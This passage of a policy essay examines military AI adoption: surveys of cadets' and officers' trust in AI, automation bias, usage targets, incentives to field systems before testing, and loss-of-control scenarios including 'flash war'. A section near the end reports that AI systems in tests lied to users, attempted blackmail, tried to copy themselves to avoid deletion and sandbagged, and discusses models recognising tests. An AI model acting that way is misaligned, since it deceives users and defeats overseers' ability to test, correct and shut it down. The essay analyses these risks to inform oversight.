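The last row of the table may overstate how often both groups rejected good advice. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so the 236 cadets should have had about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues counted 516, which suggests that they included rounds in which a cadet's first answer already matched the AI's and there was nothing to switch. They acknowledge that people may also have kept their answers because they were confident in them, so the 44 percent is poor evidence that cadets distrust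 AI.

Military training may explain why the cadets were harder to mislead, but the researchers say they can't prove it. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT made AI a common topic. The cadets were not yet officers, and neither group had a commander waiting for an answer or a friend who might die if it was wrong. Experiments on civilians can show that a time limit or a label changes people's choices, but they are a poor guide to how often soldiers will make a particular mistake.

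The test also did not cover mistakes of omission, in which people fail to act because a machine gave no warning. Some Central Command staff made that kind of mistake before the strike on the school in Minab, when they expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

### What senior officers say

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed a more senior group, officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges (Lushenko 2023, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*). Many were majors, colonels or their naval equivalents, with experience of targeting or combat. Each read one of five randomly assigned scenarios and rated their trust in the technology, and their support for it, from one to five. Four of the scenarios each paired a level of decision (tactical or strategic) with a kind of oversight (human or machine). The fifth,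 a baseline, specified neither.

Officers were least comfortable with AI that made strategic decisions under machine oversight. Their trust in it was 18.8 percent lower than the baseline, and their support was 18.3 percent lower. When people oversaw strategic AI, trust was 10.5 percent lower than the baseline, though this result was less certain.

Of the four arrangements, officers most supported tactical AI under machine oversight, in which software in effect directs soldiers on the battlefield. They supported it significantly more than they trusted it. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko's explanation was that senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust," because their leaders keep describing AI as game-changing.

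The survey measured only the gap between support and trust. It did not test Lushenko's explanation for that gap, so it is not direct evidence of institutional pressure. An officer could reasonably support a tool without fully trusting it if the tool is right 80 percent of the time and the current method is right 60 percent. Lushenko's explanation is still plausible, particularly for officers whose next promotion depends on the leaders who praise AI.

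Lushenko asked war college officers to rate their trust in nine imaginary military AI systems each. The systems varied at random in nine features, including precision, autonomy and how many civilians would die. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports the ratings on a scale from zero to one. Average trust was 0.68 for systems that shared control with people and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. It was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, and trust in the deadliest systems averaged 0.47.

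Some of the officers' comments were blunt. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But on average, officers slightly trusted even fully autonomous systems, rating them above 0.5, the midpoint between strong distrust and strong trust on this scale. They wanted human control and proof of precision, but they didn't reject AI as such.

The survey evidence is also mixed on whether fear of rivals increases trust. In the 2023 article, officers who believed that other countries' use of AI forced the United States to follow tended to trust it more. In the later article, telling officers that China or Russia had adopted a system made no difference to their trust. Fear of falling behind may accompany trust in AI without causing it.

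Both surveys took place more than two years before the Pentagon's AI strategy and the Iran war, among officers who happened to be at two colleges, so today's force may have different views. The second survey also told officers how precise each system was and how many people it would kill before they decided whether to trust it, which real users often don't know. An analyst using Maven in 2026 may not have had a current accuracy figure.

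### When lives are at stake

Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider, who later wrote *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, surveyed soldiers whose lives depend more directly on the technology. In a 2019 study, they asked troops who direct air strikes from the ground whether they would rather have a drone or a crewed aircraft overhead. According to Lushenko's summary, those surveyed preferred a crewed aircraft when ground troops were under fire.

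People flew those drones remotely, so the preference for jets wasn't distrust of AI. The soldiers may have thought that a pilot overhead could see more, or would try harder when sharing some of the danger. Either way, a soldier who would rather have a jet will still accept a drone if nothing else is in range.

The largest military sample comes from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), three researchers built a close replica of a real AI targeting tool and ran two experiments with 2,015 military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). One of the three, Shereshevsky, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The gap was widest when many civilians were likely to be harmed,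 and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

This is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers naturally defer to a machine. But the comparison was between two sources of advice, and people can check both too little. Suppose officers approve 90 percent of the bad targets a human analyst recommends and 80 percent of the bad targets software recommends. They are more skeptical of the software, but they still approve most of its mistakes.

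The effect of the extra detail is also hard to judge. The researchers say it led to more thoughtful evaluation. But it also made people more willing to accept the software's advice, which helps only when the advice is right. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the best designs push users to verify answers themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

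### Relying on a tool without trusting it

If military people are this skeptical, it is puzzling that a Patriot crew fired on a friendly jet because of a wrong symbol, or that an Israeli officer spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets.

Reports of deference may be exaggerated. Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds in Gaza were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. People may also behave more carefully in an experiment. A reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether the Israeli personnel reacted differently because they were under scrutiny. Both explanations may be partly true, but the same person can also be skeptical at some times and deferential at others.

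An officer might believe that a targeting program is wrong one time in ten but have only five hours to review 100 targets. If each check takes ten minutes, she can check 30, and the other 70 go forward unchecked. She would say in a survey that she is wary of AI, but her approvals would look like those of someone who trusted the program completely.

An order to use an AI tool can lead even skeptics to use it without checking its output. Usage figures don't fall when people stop checking, so a skeptic can skip the checks and still meet a usage target. If the output turns out to be wrong, the skeptic can blame the machine. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices* describes the worry that people who can shift blame this way will take less care.

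Kahn and colleagues similarly write that if an army's procedures told people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justified, the fault would lie with the senior leaders who made that decision rather than with an operator's automation bias. A September 2026 article in War Room, an Army War College journal, predicts that people in very fast systems will start approving decisions in batches and deferring too much to AI. We would expect the same of the officer with 100 targets.

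The right remedy depends on the cause. The Army had taught Patriot crews to trust their system, so better training was a sensible response. Training would do little for the officer with 100 targets, who already knows the program makes mistakes. She needs fewer targets, more colleagues, or permission to leave some targets unapproved.

The available studies suggest that military personnel are moderately skeptical of AI and harder to mislead than civilians, at least when they have nothing to lose by saying no. This counts against the simplest worry about premature reliance, that soldiers will believe whatever the screen shows. Lushenko warns that some users may even be so skeptical that they keep intervening and lose the benefit of the AI. But skepticism gives limited protection against premature reliance if the organization doesn't leave people time to act on it.

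### How to test a usage target

Neither the aircraft tests nor Lushenko's surveys involved a language model, an order from a superior or a usage target. The Israeli experiment compared sources of advice and levels of detail. So the effect of a commander monitoring how much people use AI, the pressure that now matters most at the Pentagon, is still unknown.

Language models could make the problem worse. Comparing a wing with a picture takes seconds, but checking a well-written summary means going back to the original documents. A good model is also right much more often than the advice in the aircraft tests, which was probably wrong about half the time, and people may stop looking for mistakes when they seldom find any. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation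 than with automation whose accuracy varied.

The Pentagon could test the effect of a usage target on staff who already use GenAI.mil. Researchers could give 330 analysts the same fictional intelligence reports to summarize during a shift. Each of the first ten reports would come with an AI-written draft containing one planted error, such as an invented source, a wrong coordinate or a building record years out of date. The analysts could choose whether to use AI for the remaining reports.

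The researchers would randomly divide the analysts into three equal groups. The first group would work as they liked. The researchers would tell the second group that their commander would see how much each person used AI, and the third that the commander would also see how many errors each person caught. Half of each group would have a full shift to finish, and the other half would have half a shift. Everyone would rate their trust in the AI before and after.

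That should be enough people to detect a moderate effect. If analysts normally catch 60 percent of the errors and a usage target lowers this to 50 percent, researchers would need about 390 planted errors in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. This assumes that every catch is independent, but careful analysts tend to catch more errors than careless ones, so each person's results are correlated. With a moderate correlation of 0.2, each group would need about 110 people with ten errors each.

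If the second group caught fewer errors than the first but trusted the AI no more, the target would have increased reliance on the AI without increasing trust in it. If their trust also rose, the target would have changed their beliefs about the AI, and training might help. If the two groups caught the same number of errors, usage targets would be less dangerous than they seem, at least over one shift. The researchers should repeat the test after a few months of ordinary use, when analysts are used to a model that is nearly always right.

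If analysts in the third group caught as many errors as those in the first, a simple fix would be enough. The Pentagon could keep counting users as long as it also planted a few mistakes each month and counted how many people found them.

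## From early fielding to loss of control

If usage targets make analysts check AI less carefully, they could contribute to a loss of control. In this argument, superiors reward officials for speed, so the officials accept an AI system before anyone knows how it fails. Units come to depend on the system and check its output less. It then fails in a way that nobody can correct in time. Other units using the same model may experience the same failure, or an enemy may mistake the failure for a deliberate attack.

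There is good evidence that rewards for speed lead to skipped tests, though some of the best comes from aircraft rather than AI. There is very little evidence that a military AI failure has spread across many units, or that an enemy has misread such a failure.

### Where the argument comes from

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, set out much of this argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He accepted the case for technological superiority but expected complex and opaque technologies to cause accidents. He predicted that on a number of occasions the American national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates." A stronger military can deter attacks but not accidents. New technology also spreads quickly to countries that spend less on safety, and their accidents could affect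 the United States too.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argued in Foreign Affairs (2019) that the real danger for each country was that the perception of an AI race would prompt everyone to rush to deploy unsafe systems, rather than that the country would fall behind. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he denied that this competition was an arms race in the usual sense, partly because US defense spending on AI research and development was only about $5 billion in fiscal 2020. That part of his case is now much weaker, since the request for AI-related investments in fiscal 2027 is $58.5 billion, although the two figures may not cover the same things. But his worry that militaries will skip tests doesn't depend on the level of spending.

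Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents. They argued that this division draws attention to the last event before the harm, when the cause may lie much earlier, in the incentives of people who meant no harm. They called looking for these earlier causes a structural perspective on risk. One of their examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

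Investigators could establish all this about Uber. Sullivan points out that in the armed forces, the state secrets privilege and limits on government liability can keep a similar failure from outside scrutiny. He also describes Test in Ukraine, a government-backed program that lets foreign companies try out weapons at the front. The head of the organization that runs it advertises that companies don't have to wait months for testing permits. If a weapon fails, Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer the harm. Ukraine may reasonably accept that risk, since it is fighting for survival and gets better weapons sooner, but an army at peace doesn't have the same justification.

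### When it pays an official to field early

A simple model shows how an official's interests can differ from the country's. An official who considers only personal interest will field a system early when

B > p × L × s

B is the official's personal benefit from approving the system now rather than waiting for more tests. The probability of a serious failure that waiting would have prevented is p. L is the total loss from that failure, and s is the share the official bears, for example through blame or a missed promotion. The force as a whole bears all of the loss, so it should compare its own benefit with p × L.

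The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a failure would cost $50 million, counting lives and equipment, and having the system now is worth $2 million to the force. A project leader would gain $20,000 from a bonus and better promotion prospects. A network security official would get little credit for approving the system but would have to sign for the risk.

| | Project leader | Security official | Whole force |
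|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of approving now | $20,000 | $1,000 | $2 million |
| Share of the loss borne | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |
| Better off approving if the chance of failure is below | 40% | 0.2% | 4% |

If the system has a 10 percent chance of failing, the project leader will approve it out of self-interest, although the force can expect to lose $5 million for a gain of $2 million. If the chance is 1 percent, the force would benefit from having the system, but the security official will block it, also out of self-interest.

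In this model, longer terms in the job could help much more than holding back the project leader's bonus until the system had proved itself. If longer terms raised the leader's share of the loss to 0.5 percent, the leader would approve only when the chance of failure was below 8 percent. At a 10 percent chance of failure, holding back the bonus would reduce its expected value only from $20,000 to $18,000, still far more than the leader's current $5,000 share of the expected loss.

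In reality, officials rarely know the probability of failure. Scharre writes that engineers, testers and program managers are "flying in the dark" with new technology, which is why they test it. An official who skips a test saves time and avoids learning an estimate of the risk that might make approval hard to defend. The journal article *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* explains why managers may give superiors an optimistic account. A program can't prove its worth if someone cancels it early, and it competes with other programs for money. Some managers exaggerate deliberately and others come to believe their own story, but in both cases their superiors underestimate the risk. But the model is too cynical about many officers, who care far more about their troops than about a bonus.

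*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper, applies a similar logic to countries, which may rush to deploy a risky technology for fear that a competitor will benefit first. A project leader has a reason to hurry even without a foreign rival, because the bonus doesn't depend on how far behind the enemy is or whether there is one.

The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to take off like a helicopter, is the clearest example of a deadline leading to skipped tests. Its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, a condition in which a descending rotor loses lift in its own disturbed air. Scharre reports that congressional investigators blamed schedule pressure. In April 2000, vortex ring state caused a crash that killed 19 servicemembers. The program manager said that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than doing all the testing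 they could. There is no AI case in the public record with such a direct link between a deadline, skipped tests and deaths.

### Dependence and checking

Early fielding does little damage if units ignore the new system, and they sometimes do. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, describes the Army's attempt to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, which he witnessed as an aviation officer. The Shadow took too long to launch, couldn't fly in some of the wind and rain that Apaches could handle, and gave busy crews more work. Units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed.

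The Army nevertheless continued the program until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron the top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. Steckler blames a culture that promotes people who report success, and a lack of ways for junior leaders to raise concerns. The Army wasted hundreds of millions of dollars, but crews could not lose control of a bad tool they had left behind.

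The argument therefore applies mainly to tools that usually work well, because staff build their work around those. Danzig warned that it is extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, to regain control of a technology after coming to depend on it. In an interview with Breaking Defense (2018), he compared the problem to the start of the First World War. The Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without involving France, and his generals said no, because nobody could change the complex mobilization plans in time. Historians still debate how much the railroad timetables in those plans contributed to the war. The Pentagon had a milder version of the problem in 2026, when it kept using Claude after calling Anthropic a threat to national security.

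Breaking Defense points out that a person who gets all the relevant data from a machine isn't really an independent check on its mistakes. If software mistakes construction workers carrying pipes for insurgents with rocket launchers, an officer who sees only its labels has little reason to object. Kahn and colleagues also warn that automation bias can erode a user's ability to control an AI system.

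Even a system's confidence scores may be a poor guide to which results need checking. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes a test of an experimental Project Maven algorithm that looked for surface-to-surface missiles. Its training data showed a single missile from an oblique angle. When testers gave it several missiles seen from almost directly above, it worked about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence in its wrong answers. A hurried analyst who checked only the low-confidence results would have missed those errors. Testers found the fault, as they were supposed to, but a test that used only the original angle could easily have missed it.

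### Stopping a failure in time

Financial markets show how fast software can cause trouble without any aims of its own. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs reacted to each other and wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes, though prices soon recovered. Regulators now use circuit breakers, which halt trading if a price moves too quickly. Battlefields have nothing similar, as Scharre noted in Foreign Policy (2018), because no regulator can order two armies to pause.

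Whether people can stop a program often depends on decisions its designers made before they released it. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre contrasts two cyberweapons. Stuxnet, which attacked Iranian centrifuges, infected computers in 150 countries, but its safeguards, including a date on which it would shut itself down, prevented collateral damage. NotPetya, a Russian worm released in 2017, had no such safeguards and spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets, doing $10 billion in damage. Neither was AI, but a government rushing to use a cyberweapon might well leave out the shutdown date.

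Sharing a model affects how many units fail at once more than how often each one fails. Suppose ten headquarters each have a 10 percent chance of using software that a new kind of decoy can fool. On average, the decoy will fool one of them, whether or not they share a model. But the chance that it fools all ten is one in ten billion if they use different programs with unrelated faults, and 10 percent if they all use the same model. A test of average accuracy wouldn't reveal the difference. Having eight suppliers of frontier models should help the Pentagon, but only if units use different models and those models don't share the same weaknesses.

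An enemy might also mistake a failure for an attack. In September 1983, Soviet early-warning equipment showed several American missiles approaching, but Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) argues that an AI in his place could have started a nuclear war. It also cites MonsterMind, a National Security Agency program revealed in 2014, which was meant to block cyberattacks automatically and might later have retaliated without human involvement. If two countries had such systems, an error by one could set off a series of attacks before anyone could intervene, which the paper calls a "flash war."

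That is plausible, but nobody has seen it happen. In one real case of misread intent, Iranian leaders believed the USS Vincennes had deliberately shot down their airliner in 1988, and that belief seems to have helped persuade them to accept a ceasefire with Iraq. Iran's leaders had weeks to decide how to respond, whereas two automated systems might have seconds.

An argument with so many steps can easily sound more likely than it is. Suppose a reward for speed leads to early acceptance half the time, and each later step also follows half the time. With five such steps, about 3 percent of systems would reach the last step, or about 12 of the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon has counted. In practice, most of those uses couldn't cause a catastrophe, and the steps aren't independent, because a unit that depends on a tool will probably check it less. The example only shows that a small risk per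 system can matter in an organization with hundreds of them.

### Do developer-focused arguments miss this?

Bureaucratic pressure matters whether or not an AI developer has done its job, although most warnings about AI concern the developers. A model that followed its instructions perfectly could still contribute to a disaster if an army gave it an outdated target list and no time for checks. A misaligned model would also be more dangerous in a hurried organization, because fewer people would be looking for signs of trouble.

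Alignment researchers have considered organizations, so the claim that the usual warnings leave them out is too strong. Hendrycks and colleagues divide catastrophic AI risks into malicious use, AI races, organizational risks and rogue AIs. A commenter on the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* read the author as saying that negligent but unintended events might account for most of the existential risk from AI.

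These writers seem to pay less attention to the career incentives of the officials who buy and use AI. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who accept a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons because they otherwise face a 99 percent chance of losing a war. A project leader with a delivery target might take a similar risk in peacetime without weighing it against anything. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* proposes, among other remedies, making companies legally liable for what their AI does. This would make developers bear more of the loss, but it wouldn't change how much the project leader bears.

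However, reforming the buyer can't replace work on the model. According to CNAS, AI systems in tests have lied to users, tried to blackmail them, secretly tried to copy themselves to avoid deletion, and deliberately performed badly. Scharre calls such scheming a new kind of insider threat for armed forces. There is no public evidence of it in a fielded military system. But to do badly on a test deliberately, a model must have some way of recognizing the test, and a model that recognizes tests can also behave better during them than it will afterwards.

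Suppose one model in 100 has a dangerous hidden aim and the Pentagon's checks catch 80 percent of them. One in 500 models would be dangerous and still pass. If rushing lowered the catch rate to 40 percent, three in 500 would. Restoring the skipped tests would prevent most of those failures. But if the dangerous models could recognize the tests, the checks might catch almost none of them, however long the testers took. The developer would then have to make such models rarer, or find ways to detect hidden aims without relying on how a model behaves in tests it can recognize. The Pentagon could help by monitoring models during real work and by making its tests harder to distinguish from that work.

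### Bureaucracy mostly delays AI

The most obvious objection is that armed forces are far more likely to adopt AI too slowly. Steckler identifies eight bottlenecks, using autonomous drones as his main example:

- technical problems, such as recognizing targets with the small computers a cheap drone can carry
- cultural inertia among officers who built their careers on older weapons
- bureaucratic processes for buying equipment
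- political obstacles, including members of Congress who protect jobs in their districts
- industrial challenges, such as dependence on Chinese motors and batteries
- testing and evaluation
- the difficulty of fitting new systems into units, with the necessary training and doctrine
- the time people take to approve missions and the use of force

The Army needed 12 years to replace its fitness test, so Steckler doubts that it can quickly transform how it fights. The Navy awarded the contract for the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012. The aircraft first flew a year later but wasn't cleared for operations until 2019, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of it. Even when AI is ready, a commander may not want it. During fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a warship's captain put off installing an AI-based update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

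Some writers think this slowness keeps the military safe. Plummer (2025), in *The Case for Caution*, calls it possibly "the only thing saving the Pentagon from its own enthusiasm." In the 1950s, the Army reorganized itself around tactical nuclear weapons that turned out to be politically unusable, and it spent most of a decade less prepared for its actual missions. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, credits conservative engineering and the avoidance of unnecessarily complex software in critical functions with having prevented nuclear catastrophe.

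These are good reasons to doubt that the Pentagon is about to hand its wars over to machines, but a slow organization can still rush the step that matters for safety. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from concept to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. A senior Pentagon official later called that decision "acquisition malpractice." Scharre concludes that a slow bureaucracy does not protect against premature fielding.

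Several of the bottlenecks also slow software much less. A chatbot doesn't need batteries or a factory, and the Pentagon gave GenAI.mil to most of its workforce within months. Steckler expects a total war with a country like China to remove many political and bureaucratic barriers, though not the shortage of parts. If so, the delays that now protect the military from bad AI would shrink when commanders were most tempted to rely on it.

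Removing safeguards might not make adoption much faster. CNAS supports the Pentagon's emphasis on speed but calls it a fallacy that policies or ethical concerns are holding AI back. It blames slow purchasing, rigid bureaucracies and a culture that resists uncomfortable change. The Pentagon could fix much of this without reducing testing.

### The cost of waiting

Another objection is that delay has its own military risks. Steckler writes that hundreds of soldiers and marines died because mine-resistant vehicles were sent to Iraq and Afghanistan several years late. According to Graham, the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach." Robert Work, who founded Project Maven, once asked how the United States should respond if its rivals used machines that made decisions faster than people did, even if the decisions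 were bad.

Work's question has no comfortable answer. A country that insists on careful human decisions could lose if the machines' speed wins battles. But if the machines' decisions are bad enough, the faster side will waste its missiles and hit its own troops. Only realistic testing can show which is more likely, so the fear of falling behind is also a reason to pay for more testing.

Rushing a weapon into service can be reasonable. In the Second World War, the United States put the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and it lost more of them to engine problems than to enemy fire. American leaders might still reasonably have made the same choice again, because so many people were dying in the war. Rushing the M-16 rifle to Vietnam is harder to defend. It was highly prone to failure when marines got it, and they already had other rifles, so a delay would probably have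 done much less harm than delaying the B-29.

The same reasoning applies to AI. In the illustrative model, the force should approve the system when the chance of failure is below 4 percent. If an urgent threat raised the value of having it now from $2 million to $20 million, the force should accept a risk of up to 40 percent, as the self-interested project leader would. So an official with selfish motives may make the right decision in a war. The danger is that the official would still accept a 40 percent risk after the war.

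Rushing a system into the field can also leave a military with less capability than waiting would have. CNAS calls the loss of trust that sidelined Patriot in 2003 even more catastrophic than the shootdowns. Against an enemy with many more missiles, that loss of trust could have led to far more deaths than the three in the two jets.

### Ordinary accidents

A skeptic could accept all of this and still call the recorded harms ordinary military accidents. Scharre reports that more than 5,000 American servicemembers died in accidents outside combat between 2006 and 2020, nearly 32 percent of all deaths in the force. Armed forces expect some accidents when they prepare for war, and they bombed the wrong buildings and shot down friendly aircraft long before they had AI.

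This objection is largely right about the evidence so far. Nobody has shown that bureaucratic haste led a military AI system to resist correction, and the public cases fall far short of a threat to humanity. Even Danzig told Breaking Defense that "error is as important as malevolence," and the article treats error as far more likely than a hostile military AI. If "loss of control" means only machines that defy their makers, the public cases include no examples of it.

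But accidents can be foreseeable, and they can be large. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from disasters such as Chernobyl and Bhopal, says they are commonly mistaken for freak accidents. The Osprey's developers had planned to test for the phenomenon that caused the April 2000 crash. Ordinary errors can also become much larger when software repeats them. A tired analyst may mistake a bus for a troop carrier once or twice in a shift, but a model with the same weakness could do it in every headquarters that uses it until someone notices.

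How an AI error compares with an ordinary accident depends on how quickly people can detect and stop it, because a model that proposes thousands of targets a day could do more harm in a week than a careless analyst could in a career.

### China's military

If these pressures come from large bureaucracies rather than from something specific to the Pentagon, China's People's Liberation Army should have them too. It probably does, but the public evidence is much weaker because China has no equivalent of GAO that reports missed deadlines and vacant posts.

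Some of the incentives facing Chinese officers are visible from outside. Xi Jinping has given the military modernization goals for 2027, the hundredth anniversary of its founding, so senior officers need to show progress by then. In October 2025, China announced the expulsion of nine senior officers from the Communist Party and the military, including a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Fear of a purge could make officers exaggerate their progress with AI, or it could make them avoid approving anything that might fail. Without accounts from inside the system, it is hard to know which effect is stronger.

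American predictions aren't a substitute for such accounts. The National Security Commission on AI, a body created by Congress, wrote in 2021 that Russia and China were likely to test AI systems less rigorously than the United States before fielding them. That may be right, but the commission was also making a case for American investment. Five years later, the rigor of future American testing is less clear because the Pentagon has cut its independent test office.

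There is more recent research on how China might use AI than on how carefully it tests its systems. Steckler writes that China has invested in the methods of spreading new technology that the United States and its allies struggle with most. He also cites reports that China is training soldiers for "counter-AI warfare," which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. Officers who study how to fool American AI presumably know that an enemy could fool theirs. But this doesn't prove that China's military acts cautiously, since the US Army also knew about Patriot's faults and didn't train its crews to deal with them.

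Better evidence would come from Chinese purchasing notices that give both a delivery date and the tests a system must pass, from military journals that report failures, or from officers who leave the country. If deadlines got shorter while testing requirements stayed the same or grew, that would count against the idea that haste is reducing testing. If testing requirements were also cut, China would look more like the Pentagon under its January 2026 strategy.

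Danzig argued that the United States must help its opponents keep control of their technology, through agreed reporting systems, shared controls and common contingency plans, because their accidents could also harm Americans. An agreement to report serious AI failures within minutes would be useful even if neither country knew how well the other tested its systems. With such an agreement, a commander who saw an unexplained drone attack would have some reason to call before firing back.
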